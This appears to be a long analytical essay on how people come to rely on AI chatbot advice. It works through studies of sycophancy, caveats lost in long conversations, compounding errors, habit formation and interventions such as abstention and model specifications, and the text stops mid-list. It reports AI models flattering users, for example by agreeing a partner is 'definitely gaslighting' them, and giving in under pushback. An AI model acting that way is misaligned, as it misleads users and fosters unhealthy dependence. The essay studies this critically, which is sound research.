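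The plainest version, neutral in tone and without analogies, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only analogies weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while adding both left it about the same. So an AI doesn't need charm or personal details to change many people's minds. But every participant talked to some version of the AI after hearing only the experts, so some may have switched simply because they had now heard the other side.

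The results most likely differ because the personal details were relevant to the decision in one case but not in the other. An investor's income and family are reasons to prefer one company to another. A gardening analogy may make a flood budget easier to follow, but it isn't a reason to reject one. If this is right, the employee should be more influenced by "you have two children and three months' savings, so a certain payment is worth a lot to you" than by a comparison between contracts and her favourite sport. The point about her children and savings is good advice if the rest of the assessment is sound. But it also makes an assessment of a contract the chatbot hasn't seen feel better informed than it is, because it adds information about her and not about the clause.

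Warmth alone has weak effects in these studies. In *The Decision to Verify*, some of the 199 participants got factual answers that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis, while others got the same answers in a neutral tone. Warmth made people agree more with wrong answers, but it had no clear effect on agreement overall, on accuracy or on how often people checked. The estimated effect was almost as large for correct answers, so warmth may make people slightly more likely to agree in general, but the study was probably too small to tell. Differences in participants' own checking habits were clearer, as 82 opened a website other than an AI tool for all six questions and 63 never did.

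In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and in the flood-barrier study, people who found the AI competent were more likely to side with it. But tailoring changed the investors' rankings without detectably changing their trust. A company that tested tailoring by asking users whether they trusted the chatbot could therefore wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

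### The caveat is lost

The chatbot began by telling the employee that it had not seen her contract. Suppose she replies that her manager says everyone signs this agreement and nobody enforces the clause. The manager may be right, but has a reason to say so. The chatbot still doesn't know the clause's wording, so its caveat still applies. But a chatbot that tends to agree may answer that the clause shouldn't be a problem in that case.

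Anthropic measured something close to this in its study of personal guidance, which covers about 38,000 conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026. An automated grader assessed whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where the user did not push back and 18% of those where the user did. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, when it should have said that it had heard only that person's side.

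The doubling from 9% to 18% doesn't prove that pressure makes Claude give in. Users pushed back more in conversations about relationships (21%, compared with 15% elsewhere), where Claude was also more sycophantic, but a rough calculation from the published rates suggests that this explains only about one of the nine percentage points. Conversation length is harder to rule out, because a longer conversation gives users more chances to object and Claude more chances to flatter. Some of the link also comes from how sycophancy was measured, since Claude can fail to keep its position only if a user has challenged it. Anthropic's explanation is that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when a user objects and gives one side of the story. That is plausible, but the conversation logs can't confirm it.

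Anthropic also didn't count caveats. A chatbot can drop a caveat without flattering anyone, just by not repeating it. People do this in ordinary conversation too, because repeating every qualification in every sentence would be tiresome. But the employee turns to her newest question, and the warning is soon several screens up.

Anthropic tried to reduce sycophancy through training. It identified the ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create artificial conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they fitted Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic used this material in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, its newest models at the time.

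Anthropic tested its new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new models part of each conversation as if they had written the earlier replies themselves. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said in a conversation. The same tendency could make a lost caveat hard to recover, since a chatbot that has called the clause harmless will tend to keep saying so.

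Both new models were less sycophantic than their predecessors, and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

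The improvement is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused it, because much else changes between generations of models. To find out, it would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without. The company also used its own models as graders, although people checked a small sample of the grades. Since the test used conversations that had already gone wrong, it doesn't show how often the new models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

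We also don't know whether less sycophancy leads to better decisions. In 22% of the guidance conversations, users mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. The transcripts don't show whose advice they took.

### Later questions build on earlier answers

Once the clause seems settled, the employee starts planning. She now takes the previous answer for granted each time she asks a question. Suppose that each answer has a 90% chance of being right if all the earlier ones are.

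| Her question | The chatbot's answer | Chance that every answer so far is right |
|---|---|---|
| Is the offer fair? | Yes, though it has not seen the contract | 90% |
| Does the non-compete clause matter? | Not much, since it probably covers only direct competitors | 81% |
| Could she work for one of the firm's suppliers? | Yes, because a supplier is not a competitor | 73% |
| How long must the severance pay last? | About three months, since suppliers are hiring | 66% |
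| Can she renew the lease on her flat? | Yes, the pay will cover the rent until then | 59% |

The last figure is five 0.9s multiplied together. None of the answers is careless, and the chatbot could truthfully say it was 90% sure of the last one, assuming the earlier ones were right. But the employee is about to sign a lease, so she needs to know the chance that the whole plan will work, which is 59%. The chatbot gave its only caveat with the first answer, when the question was about severance pay rather than where she would live.

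This is the danger of accepted premises mentioned earlier. The employee accepted "the clause is harmless" to settle one question, and within the hour the answers to three others depend on it.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the first answer were 90% reliable and each later one 98%, the whole chain would hold 83% of the time. Five equally reliable answers would each have to be about 98% reliable for the chain to hold 90% of the time. A broken chain doesn't always lead to a bad outcome. The clause might cover suppliers, for instance, and the old firm might never enforce it. A later answer can also expose an earlier mistake, as when the chatbot asks for the exact wording of the clause before discussing suppliers.

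The example does show why it helps to act on a caveat early. If, after her second question, the employee pasted in the clause and it confirmed the chatbot's second and third answers, the chance that the whole plan holds would rise from 59% to 73%. If the clause contradicted them, she would find out before planning anything around them.

Little direct evidence shows that reliance deepens in this way. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of how software engineering students experience their reliance on AI, describes two participants who got stuck and asked the AI for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. Another student, who used AI for parts of a project that were entirely new to them, said it "started changing a ton of things at once", which made it hard to tell whether it was on the right track. The researchers call this kind of reliance self-reinforcing.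 That may be right, but these are a few students' recollections, and people who are stuck naturally look for more help. The students also had code that could visibly fail, while the employee's plan could look fine for months.

### When following the adviser is sensible

All of this is less worrying if the adviser is usually right. An experiment that mostly shows people the adviser's mistakes can make even sensible reliance look foolish.

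Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the quiz avoids this problem because the AI was nearly always wrong, so consulting it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know how bad it was. Those who had the AI and played for money reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right would expect to gain almost 5 cents by answering and nothing by declining. Given what they believed, it made sense for most of them to answer. Their mistake was overconfidence, which people who have mostly had good answers from chatbots could easily fall into without being lazy.

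Shaw and Nave's results support the objection more than one might expect. They deliberately made their chatbot wrong about half the time, so someone who followed it blindly would have solved about 50% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 45.8% that people solved alone. People with access to it averaged about 51%, so even this unreliable adviser did them no harm overall. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

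That advantage disappeared when people were given money and feedback. They then solved 64.2% of the puzzles alone and 63.3% with the chatbot available. The gap between how often they followed correct and wrong advice also grew, from about 8 percentage points to 35. So people had some ability to tell good advice from bad but mostly hadn't been using it. Not bothering to check is reasonable for a puzzle that pays nothing, but much less so for a contract that decides where someone can work.

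An experiment could answer the objection more directly if its adviser were right about as often as a real one, perhaps 95% of the time, and participants had a chance to learn that rate. They would also need something to lose and a way to check the advice that took a known amount of time or money. The researchers could then use the rule given earlier to work out when checking was worthwhile. People who trust the adviser sensibly should check when the stakes are high and checking takes little time or money, and skip it otherwise. The adviser's reliability would not justify skipping the check in both cases.

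Testing whether people lose track of caveats would require a longer conversation. Researchers could plant an error in the first of five answers, with a caveat about that point, and repeat the caveat to a random half of the participants before the final decision. The repetition adds no information, so it should make little difference to people who have kept the caveat in mind and judged the risk worth taking. If many more of the reminded participants than the others go back to check the first answer, they had probably lost track of the caveat.

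## How repeated conversations become a habit of asking

Suppose the employee signs the agreement and nothing goes wrong. The following week she asks the chatbot how to word her farewell email, then whether a former colleague's reply sounds cold, then whether to tell her parents that she has lost her job. The answers are quick and kind. After a month she opens the chatbot before thinking about who else she could ask.

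Dependence might grow through a loop. A chatbot's advice feels helpful, so the person returns to it sooner. As she asks the chatbot more, she asks other people less, and they are most likely to tell her when its advice was wrong. Since she seldom hears about its mistakes, its advice keeps feeling helpful. Each step is plausible, but researchers have tested some much better than others, and none of the studies below follows the same people through the whole loop.

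| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agreeable advice makes people want to return | Randomised experiments, which measured intentions |
| They return more often | Comparisons between users, based on their own reports |
| They ask other people less | Experiments found changed preferences, but one that measured time spent with others found no change |
| They discover fewer of the adviser's errors | No direct test |

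### Why people want to come back

People may return to a chatbot because it agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. These figures come from the 2025 preprint; *Science* published the paper in 2026.

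In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, they were also about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. This may matter later in the loop, because someone who never goes back to the other person won't hear their side.

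Willingness to return after one conversation does not amount to the "dependence" in the paper's title. People may also have been reacting against the other AI, which in the reading experiment said the narrator was wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, avoided that problem by adding a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of their studies, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, then chose which they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

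There is less evidence that people who like the advice come back more often. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, dependent participants typically said their chatbot use had "increased a lot" over time, while the others said theirs had "increased a little". How often people turned to a chatbot seemed a better sign of dependence than how long they stayed. If so, ten one-minute questions a day might be more worrying than one long conversation a week. But participants were describing their own past use, which can't show whether frequent use led to dependence or the other way round.

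### Three weeks of agreeable advice

For their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to use one of the three kinds of AI or no AI. Those using an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters. The researchers deliberately picked topics on which easy agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three AIs ran on GPT-4o with different instructions.

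Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, which is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would lean further towards AI roughly 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI's style made no difference.

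The difference between people with an agreeable AI and those with an impartial one appeared early in the three weeks and then held steady, whereas the loop predicts that it should grow. We also can't tell how far either group moved from where it began, because the first survey covered chatbots in general and the weekly ones covered the participant's own AI. People without an AI did not answer the weekly questions. The safest reading is that people are somewhat more inclined to choose an AI over their friends when it is agreeable than when it is impartial.

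The main reason seems to be that people felt understood by the AI, which accounted for 59% of the difference in the statistical analysis. Finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. These explanations overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty did not account for the difference. The researchers controlled which AI people talked to but not how understood they felt, so some related feeling could be responsible instead. But if this explanation is right, a caveat such as "I may be wrong" doesn't address much of what draws people back. It might lower the employee's confidence in an answer without making the chatbot any less pleasant to confide in.

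Participants felt more understood as the sessions went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic AI, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. Their mood after each conversation and their certainty stayed level or declined slightly.

Participants with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral AI (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with others. In a separate study, 592 people had one conversation about a personal problem. Those who had the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. That feeling is the most direct sign here that a conversation with an AI can take the place of one with a person. It would be more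 encouraging if the AI had helped them think instead of following instructions to agree.

### A month of daily conversations

In an older, slightly longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) worked with OpenAI to have people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied the topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and the medium (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice), and analysed the results for 981 people.

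These variations had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did consistently worse. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how people scored at the start, but that can't separate these explanations.

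An early version of the paper reported differences between the media and between the topics, as did a companion paper on the same participants, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Both analyses adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. This is risky because people chose how long to talk, and chose to talk longer to the voice versions, so comparing only people with similar usage times undoes some of the benefit of assigning them at random. The finding of no clear effect is probably more reliable.

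The study also measured dependence more narrowly than the employee's case requires. Participants rated statements such as one about being unable to bear losing access to the chatbot, which is closer to craving than to being unable to decide alone. Fang and colleagues suggest that heavy users who mostly want practical advice could become dependent by losing confidence in their own decisions, but they leave this for later research.

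The study also doesn't show how often people would return on their own, because participants got daily reminders and $100 for finishing. The analysis left out 1,558 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many because they skipped daily tasks and some because they hardly used the chatbot. A few of them may have lost interest, in which case the study excluded some of the people who could have shown that a habit doesn't have to form.

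### Does routine use change whom people turn to?

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) draw a broader conclusion from this study in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*. They argue that people often end up getting emotional support from a general-purpose chatbot without having looked for it. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being upset, and gets a warm reply. They now think better of what an AI can offer, so they are more likely to confide in it next time. Since the chatbot is always available while friends are sometimes busy or tired, going back to friends starts to seem like an effort. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that past choices shape later ones.

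Their main evidence is two questions that the 981 ChatGPT users answered before and after the month. Participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a person, so they could say yes to both.

| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
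| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The result for the open-ended group fits the argument, since these people moved towards AI without being told to discuss anything personal. Their smaller move away from people was not significantly different from the non-personal group's. But the non-personal group's result counts against the idea that routine use is enough. That group's daily prompts included asking for budgeting ideas and for help deciding whether to confront a noisy neighbour, yet a month of such practical advice barely changed where people would take a personal problem.

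The groups also differed before the month began. Of the people assigned to personal topics, 31.6% already favoured talking to an AI, compared with 20.2% of those assigned to non-personal topics. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. Uneven dropout could produce one, for example if people who disliked confiding in an AI were more likely to leave the personal group. The analysis adjusts for initial preference, but dropout may have left other differences too.

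Two experiments in Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, provide a better test. People recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

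This is weaker evidence of a pull towards AI than it looks, because most people already preferred AI before the conversations. The published group sizes imply that about 68% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had already preferred one, as had about 62% of those who went on to talk to a stranger. Talking to an AI raised the figure by about 2 points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by about 17, though the wording of the question changed slightly in between. One likely reason for the drop is that people found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected.

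Path dependence therefore seems to work in both directions, and a short conversation with a person may be enough to change someone's course. If that holds outside the laboratory, the main danger for the employee is that she will have fewer of the conversations with people that might bring her back, not that she will be won over by the chatbot in one evening. These findings concern stated preferences, however, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe whom people turned to in daily life.

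### What conversation logs can show

Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call situational disempowerment in 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values. A chatbot that convinced the employee that a damaging clause was harmless would disempower her even if she never used it again. Someone could also depend on an adviser without being disempowered, if it kept their beliefs accurate and respected their values.

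A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers had a Claude model grade each conversation's potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential was rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

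The researchers graded "reliance and dependency" separately, as something that might make disempowerment more likely. They rated about 1 in 2,500 conversations as severe. One group of these users asked about practically everything, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running into message limits. In about a quarter of the moderate and severe cases, the user had no other support or had rejected it. Some of these people, like the tenant who can't afford a lawyer, may have had nobody else to ask.

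The clearest examples of a habit of asking involved scripts for what to say to other people. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say to someone they were romantically interested in, sent what Claude wrote with little or no change, and came back for the next message. This went on for 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and Claude supplied the emojis and told users how many hours to wait before replying. When people handed over decisions like these, they most often came back at each new step without handing over bigger ones, although a substantial number of conversations did escalate.

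A single transcript can't show that anyone became dependent, even though these users sound dependent. Like the record of the employee's first evening, it leaves out what came before and after. A user who asks Claude to word every message might always have found this hard, or might go back to writing her own once the relationship settles down.

The published rates are also per conversation, so they don't show what share of people are affected, which could be much lower or higher. If dependent users have ten times as many conversations as everyone else and their dependence is obvious in all of them, a rate of 1 in 2,500 conversations means that about 1 user in 25,000 is severely dependent. If they have only as many conversations as other people and reveal their dependence in one out of twenty, the same rate means that 1 user in 125 is.

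### Why the rise over a year is hard to interpret

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. People were discussing relationships and other high-risk subjects more often by the end, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

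The rise may still reflect a change in which conversations users rated. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 500 are complaints about simple errors and 40 are potentially disempowering. A year later the model makes fewer simple errors, so there are only 100 such complaints, and everything else is the same. Users now rate 600 conversations, and the potentially disempowering share has risen from 4% to 6.7%, although there are still 40 cases. The researchers raise this possibility, and also suggest that people may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. They note that the increase roughly coincided with new model releases, but they can't separate these causes.

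The above-average approval of potentially disempowering conversations also bears on the last step of the loop, undiscovered errors. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, but stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. We would expect this if people stop approving of bad advice only once they notice it was bad. The pattern is partly true by definition, though, because one sign that users had acted against their values was that they said they regretted it.

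### When use is stable, helpful or limits itself

Reliance mostly didn't grow steadily in the studies that followed people over time, which makes the loop less convincing. In the three-week study, the preference for the sycophantic AI appeared early and then stayed level. In the month-long study, the researchers looked for extreme daily use and found none. People with high emotional dependence after the first week tended to have lower scores by the end, but this is weak evidence of recovery because unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway.

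Some people also benefit. In the early version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that participants were on average less lonely after the month, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't attribute the change to the conversations. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which people who used companion chatbots more often were more attached to them. The more attached people tended to have greater well-being but a less clear sense of self.

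Asking a chatbot doesn't always replace asking people, either. In the JUSTICE survey described earlier, people who took a legal problem to a chatbot used about twice as many sources of help as those who didn't. The chatbot users may have had harder problems or been more determined, so this doesn't show that chatbots encourage people to look further. But it is evidence against the idea that most users stop asking anyone else.

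There is little direct evidence that use limits itself, and the studies are short. The loop may break where mistakes show up quickly. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who were paid for correct answers and told at once whether they were right rejected about twice as much of the wrong advice as other participants did. A programmer whose code crashes gets this kind of correction all day. The employee seldom does, and if a message to her former colleague was clumsy, he may never tell her. If so, a habit of asking should grow most easily where people are slowest to learn that the advice was bad, which is often the case with personal advice.

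## Boundaries that could limit dependence

If nobody tells the employee when the chatbot's advice was bad, her mistakes will do little to limit how often she asks. A boundary might do more. A boundary is any limit on the adviser, the interface or the service that is meant to keep people from relying on the adviser more than is good for them. "Have a lawyer read it" was a boundary, but it could work only if she acted on it, and she didn't. It therefore helps to ask whether a boundary still works when the user ignores it.

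| Boundary | What happens if the user ignores it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot repeats a caveat or suggests asking someone else | Nothing changes |
| The chatbot asks for her view before it answers | She can type anything, and the answer follows |
| The interface demands a first answer or makes her wait | She has to go through the step, but needn't think about it |
| The chatbot withholds its verdict | She has no verdict to follow, unless she gets one elsewhere |
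| A professional reviews the advice before it takes effect | The review still happens |

Boundaries further down the table leave less of the decision to the user, and some of them burden people who would have decided well anyway, so they aren't always better.

### What the chatbot could do

Suppose the severance conversation went differently. The employee writes that the offer seems fair and asks whether she should sign. The chatbot replies, "Before I answer, what would make you turn it down?" She says she would refuse if it kept her from working for one of the firm's suppliers, because that is where the jobs are. "The pay looks reasonable from what you've told me," the chatbot answers, "but I can't tell whether you could work for a supplier without reading the non-compete clause. Could you paste it in?" She doesn't, and half an hour later she says she is about to sign. "Has anyone checked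 the clause?" the chatbot asks. "It could rule out the jobs you want. If you can't reach a lawyer tonight, you could ask your employer for two more days, or ask the colleague who left in spring what a lawyer told him about it."

The opening question gives her something of her own to compare the advice with. The contrast between the judge-advisor experiments and the film quiz hints that this could help, since only the judge-advisor participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Asking also carries a risk, because a chatbot that tends to agree with users may simply endorse her answer. Asking what would change her mind is probably safer than asking what she thinks.

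The chatbot gives its opinion on the pay and holds back only on the clause, which it can't judge. It could treat a quarrel the same way. If someone asks whether their sister behaved badly, it can help them work out what to ask her without deciding who was right.

It also brings the caveat back when she has to decide. By then she may have lost track of it, and the model may no longer have it. OpenAI explains in its *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how its models should behave, that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The system then cuts part of the conversation, prioritizing keeping the newest and most relevant messages, and the user may not know which part is missing. A developer could guard against this by having the software keep a short list of unresolved caveats outside the conversation.

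The question "Has anyone checked the clause yet?" is harder to skip than the advice "you should have someone check the clause" because it calls for a reply, though the user can still answer "yes" when nobody has checked. In Biswas and Lin's conversation logs, suggestions to verify an answer were associated with more checking than expressions of uncertainty were.

The last suggestion includes a particular person she could ask that evening, which is much more informative than a general referral to "a professional", especially if she has seen that referral many times. Talking to the colleague might also help with more than the clause. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, a five-minute conversation with a stranger made people less inclined to choose an AI next time.

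None of the experiments described so far tested a conversation like this one. Each part of it is plausible, but she could ignore everything except the withheld verdict and still sign.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains its models to follow its constitution, and OpenAI does the same with the Model Spec.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and colleagues, doesn't treat dependence as bad in itself. It asks whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance. It also says that depending on an AI for information and advice is healthy only if the AI is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. It compares this to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people do even when they can't easily check what they learn. The employee's trust probably fails this condition even if the clause is harmless, since she would apparently have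 trusted the answer just as much if it had been wrong.

The constitution also tells Claude not to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in a person's interest. People go back to a trusted friend because the friendship does them good, and Claude should be engaging only in that way. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

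Askell and colleagues are also wary of some boundaries. They say that excessive caveats make an answer longer and worse. They also warn against training Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even when this doesn't serve the person, because Claude might learn more broadly that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Users can ignore these recommendations, and those who only want to vent can tell Claude to stop making them, provided there are no signs of risk.

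OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and no user or developer can override the "root" rules at the top. Its main rule on reliance, a section called "Respect real-world ties", is at this level. It forbids the assistant from entering into any relationship with users that undermines their capacity or desire for relationships with other people, and tells it to help users find their own way instead of making decisions for them. In one example, a user who is no longer sure about a partner asks whether to break up. The approved reply leaves the decision to the user and asks when things started to change, while the reply that breaks the rule answers "yes" and tells the user to move on.

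This works well for a break-up because the answer depends so much on what the user feels and wants. It would work poorly in the severance case because what a non-compete clause forbids doesn't depend on the employee's feelings. She should decide how much the supplier jobs matter to her, but she also needs somebody to tell her whether the clause rules them out, and "only you can decide" wouldn't do that.

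That section dates from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI has since updated the document, adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. The August update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The August changes seem closer to the employee's problem than the rule on companionship, because the chatbot's inability to judge a contract it hasn't read is a limit, and "nobody enforces the clause" is an unsupported premise.

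A published rule doesn't show how a model behaves. Anthropic says it will report where Claude falls short of the constitution, for example in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. OpenAI tests its models for "emotional reliance". According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines this as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The test checks whether ChatGPT avoids replies that might reinforce such dependence.

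This kind of test could easily miss dependence on advice. A model might write every message the employee sends for a year, in a businesslike tone, without encouraging any attachment. Because the test grades only the model's replies, it can't show whether people rely on the model less. Anthropic has tried to reduce sycophancy through retraining, but its grading of sycophancy has the same limitation. Better replies may well lead to better habits, but confirming that would require studying users over time.

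Both companies also benefit when people come back. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or push paid plans. If someone short of money asks about upgrading, the assistant should mention that the free plan may still be enough. But this rule doesn't constrain the people who decide what to train the models for. One of their updates in March 2026 cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other phrasing that can interrupt a conversation. OpenAI said this reflected user feedback. Another update later that month instead reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to send one more message.

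It may have been right to remove many of those caveats. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers more highly, so user feedback is not a safe way to decide which caveats a chatbot can drop. The company can also remove these boundaries whenever it wants.

### Withholding advice

When a chatbot declines to answer, it gives users no verdict to follow. Developers have worked on models that do this when they are likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention, but much less work has looked at how people respond. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement.

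Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they picked those two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone, always recommending a good option the person had not chosen. The researchers counted how often people switched to it.

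The researchers chose the silences at random to isolate people's reaction to silence. A real system would stay silent when it was likely to be wrong, so the advice it did give would be better on average, and people would have a good reason to accept more of it. In this study, the AI's recommendations were sound in both groups, so better advice can't explain any difference between the groups.

| How people rated their own financial skill | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI was sometimes silent |
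|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The AI's silences had significantly different effects depending on how skilled people believed they were. Those who thought themselves skilled accepted more advice after the AI had sometimes stayed silent. The others accepted slightly less, but that drop could easily be due to chance. How well people did on their own made no detectable difference to the effect of the silences.

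The silences seem to have kept confident people interested in the advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell over time from 57% to 41% in the group that always got advice, but rose from 61% to 67% in the other group. These figures are rough because they come from only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people get tired of comparing each recommendation with their own view. Confident people did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But in the researchers' analysis, reduced effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed.

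This is not a very encouraging way to limit dependence. The people who accepted nearly three quarters of the advice hardly changed, and the employee, who knows little about employment law, would probably be one of them. The confident people relied on the AI more, which was good for them because the advice was sound. The experiment included no bad advice, so it can't show whether silence protects anyone from it. It also lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody could take the same question to another chatbot, as the employee could in seconds.

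Withholding advice can also be paternalistic. People who ask for an opinion may reasonably resent an adviser that withholds it for their own good. Askell and colleagues note that people often find paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and partly for this reason, OpenAI prefers rules that users can override. The objection is strong when the chatbot knows the answer, but weak when it declines to judge a clause it hasn't read, because it has no informed opinion to withhold.

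When a chatbot gives no answer, people with no other adviser suffer most. A tenant facing eviction is worse off reading "No advice available" than reading an uncertain answer with the uncertain part marked. If the chatbot can't answer, it should at least explain what information it would need to help, such as the date on the eviction notice. The participants in this experiment got no such explanation for individual missing answers, and one might have made a difference to those with less confidence.

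### Making people think or check first

Designers can also change how an interface presents advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people before they can quickly accept a recommendation. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI simply gave its suggestion with an explanation, but they tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably needed it less.

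A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot has a reason not to use such a design. Users can also get around it. If the interface requires a first answer, the employee can type "fair, I think" without considering the question and carry on.

Giving people something to check may annoy them less. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. When the AI explained its answers, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on its wrong answers when it gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources let people check an answer, but few of the answers in Biswas and Lin's logs contained even a web address.

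Chatbots sometimes contradict themselves, and an interface could make this easier to see, for example by generating an answer twice and showing where the two versions disagree. The user would then know which points to check, but the comparison would not reveal mistakes that appear in both versions.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions directly. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. They earned a bonus for being right. One group saw the advice as it was, and each of the others saw it with one change:

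- **A disclaimer** encouraged people to verify the answer.
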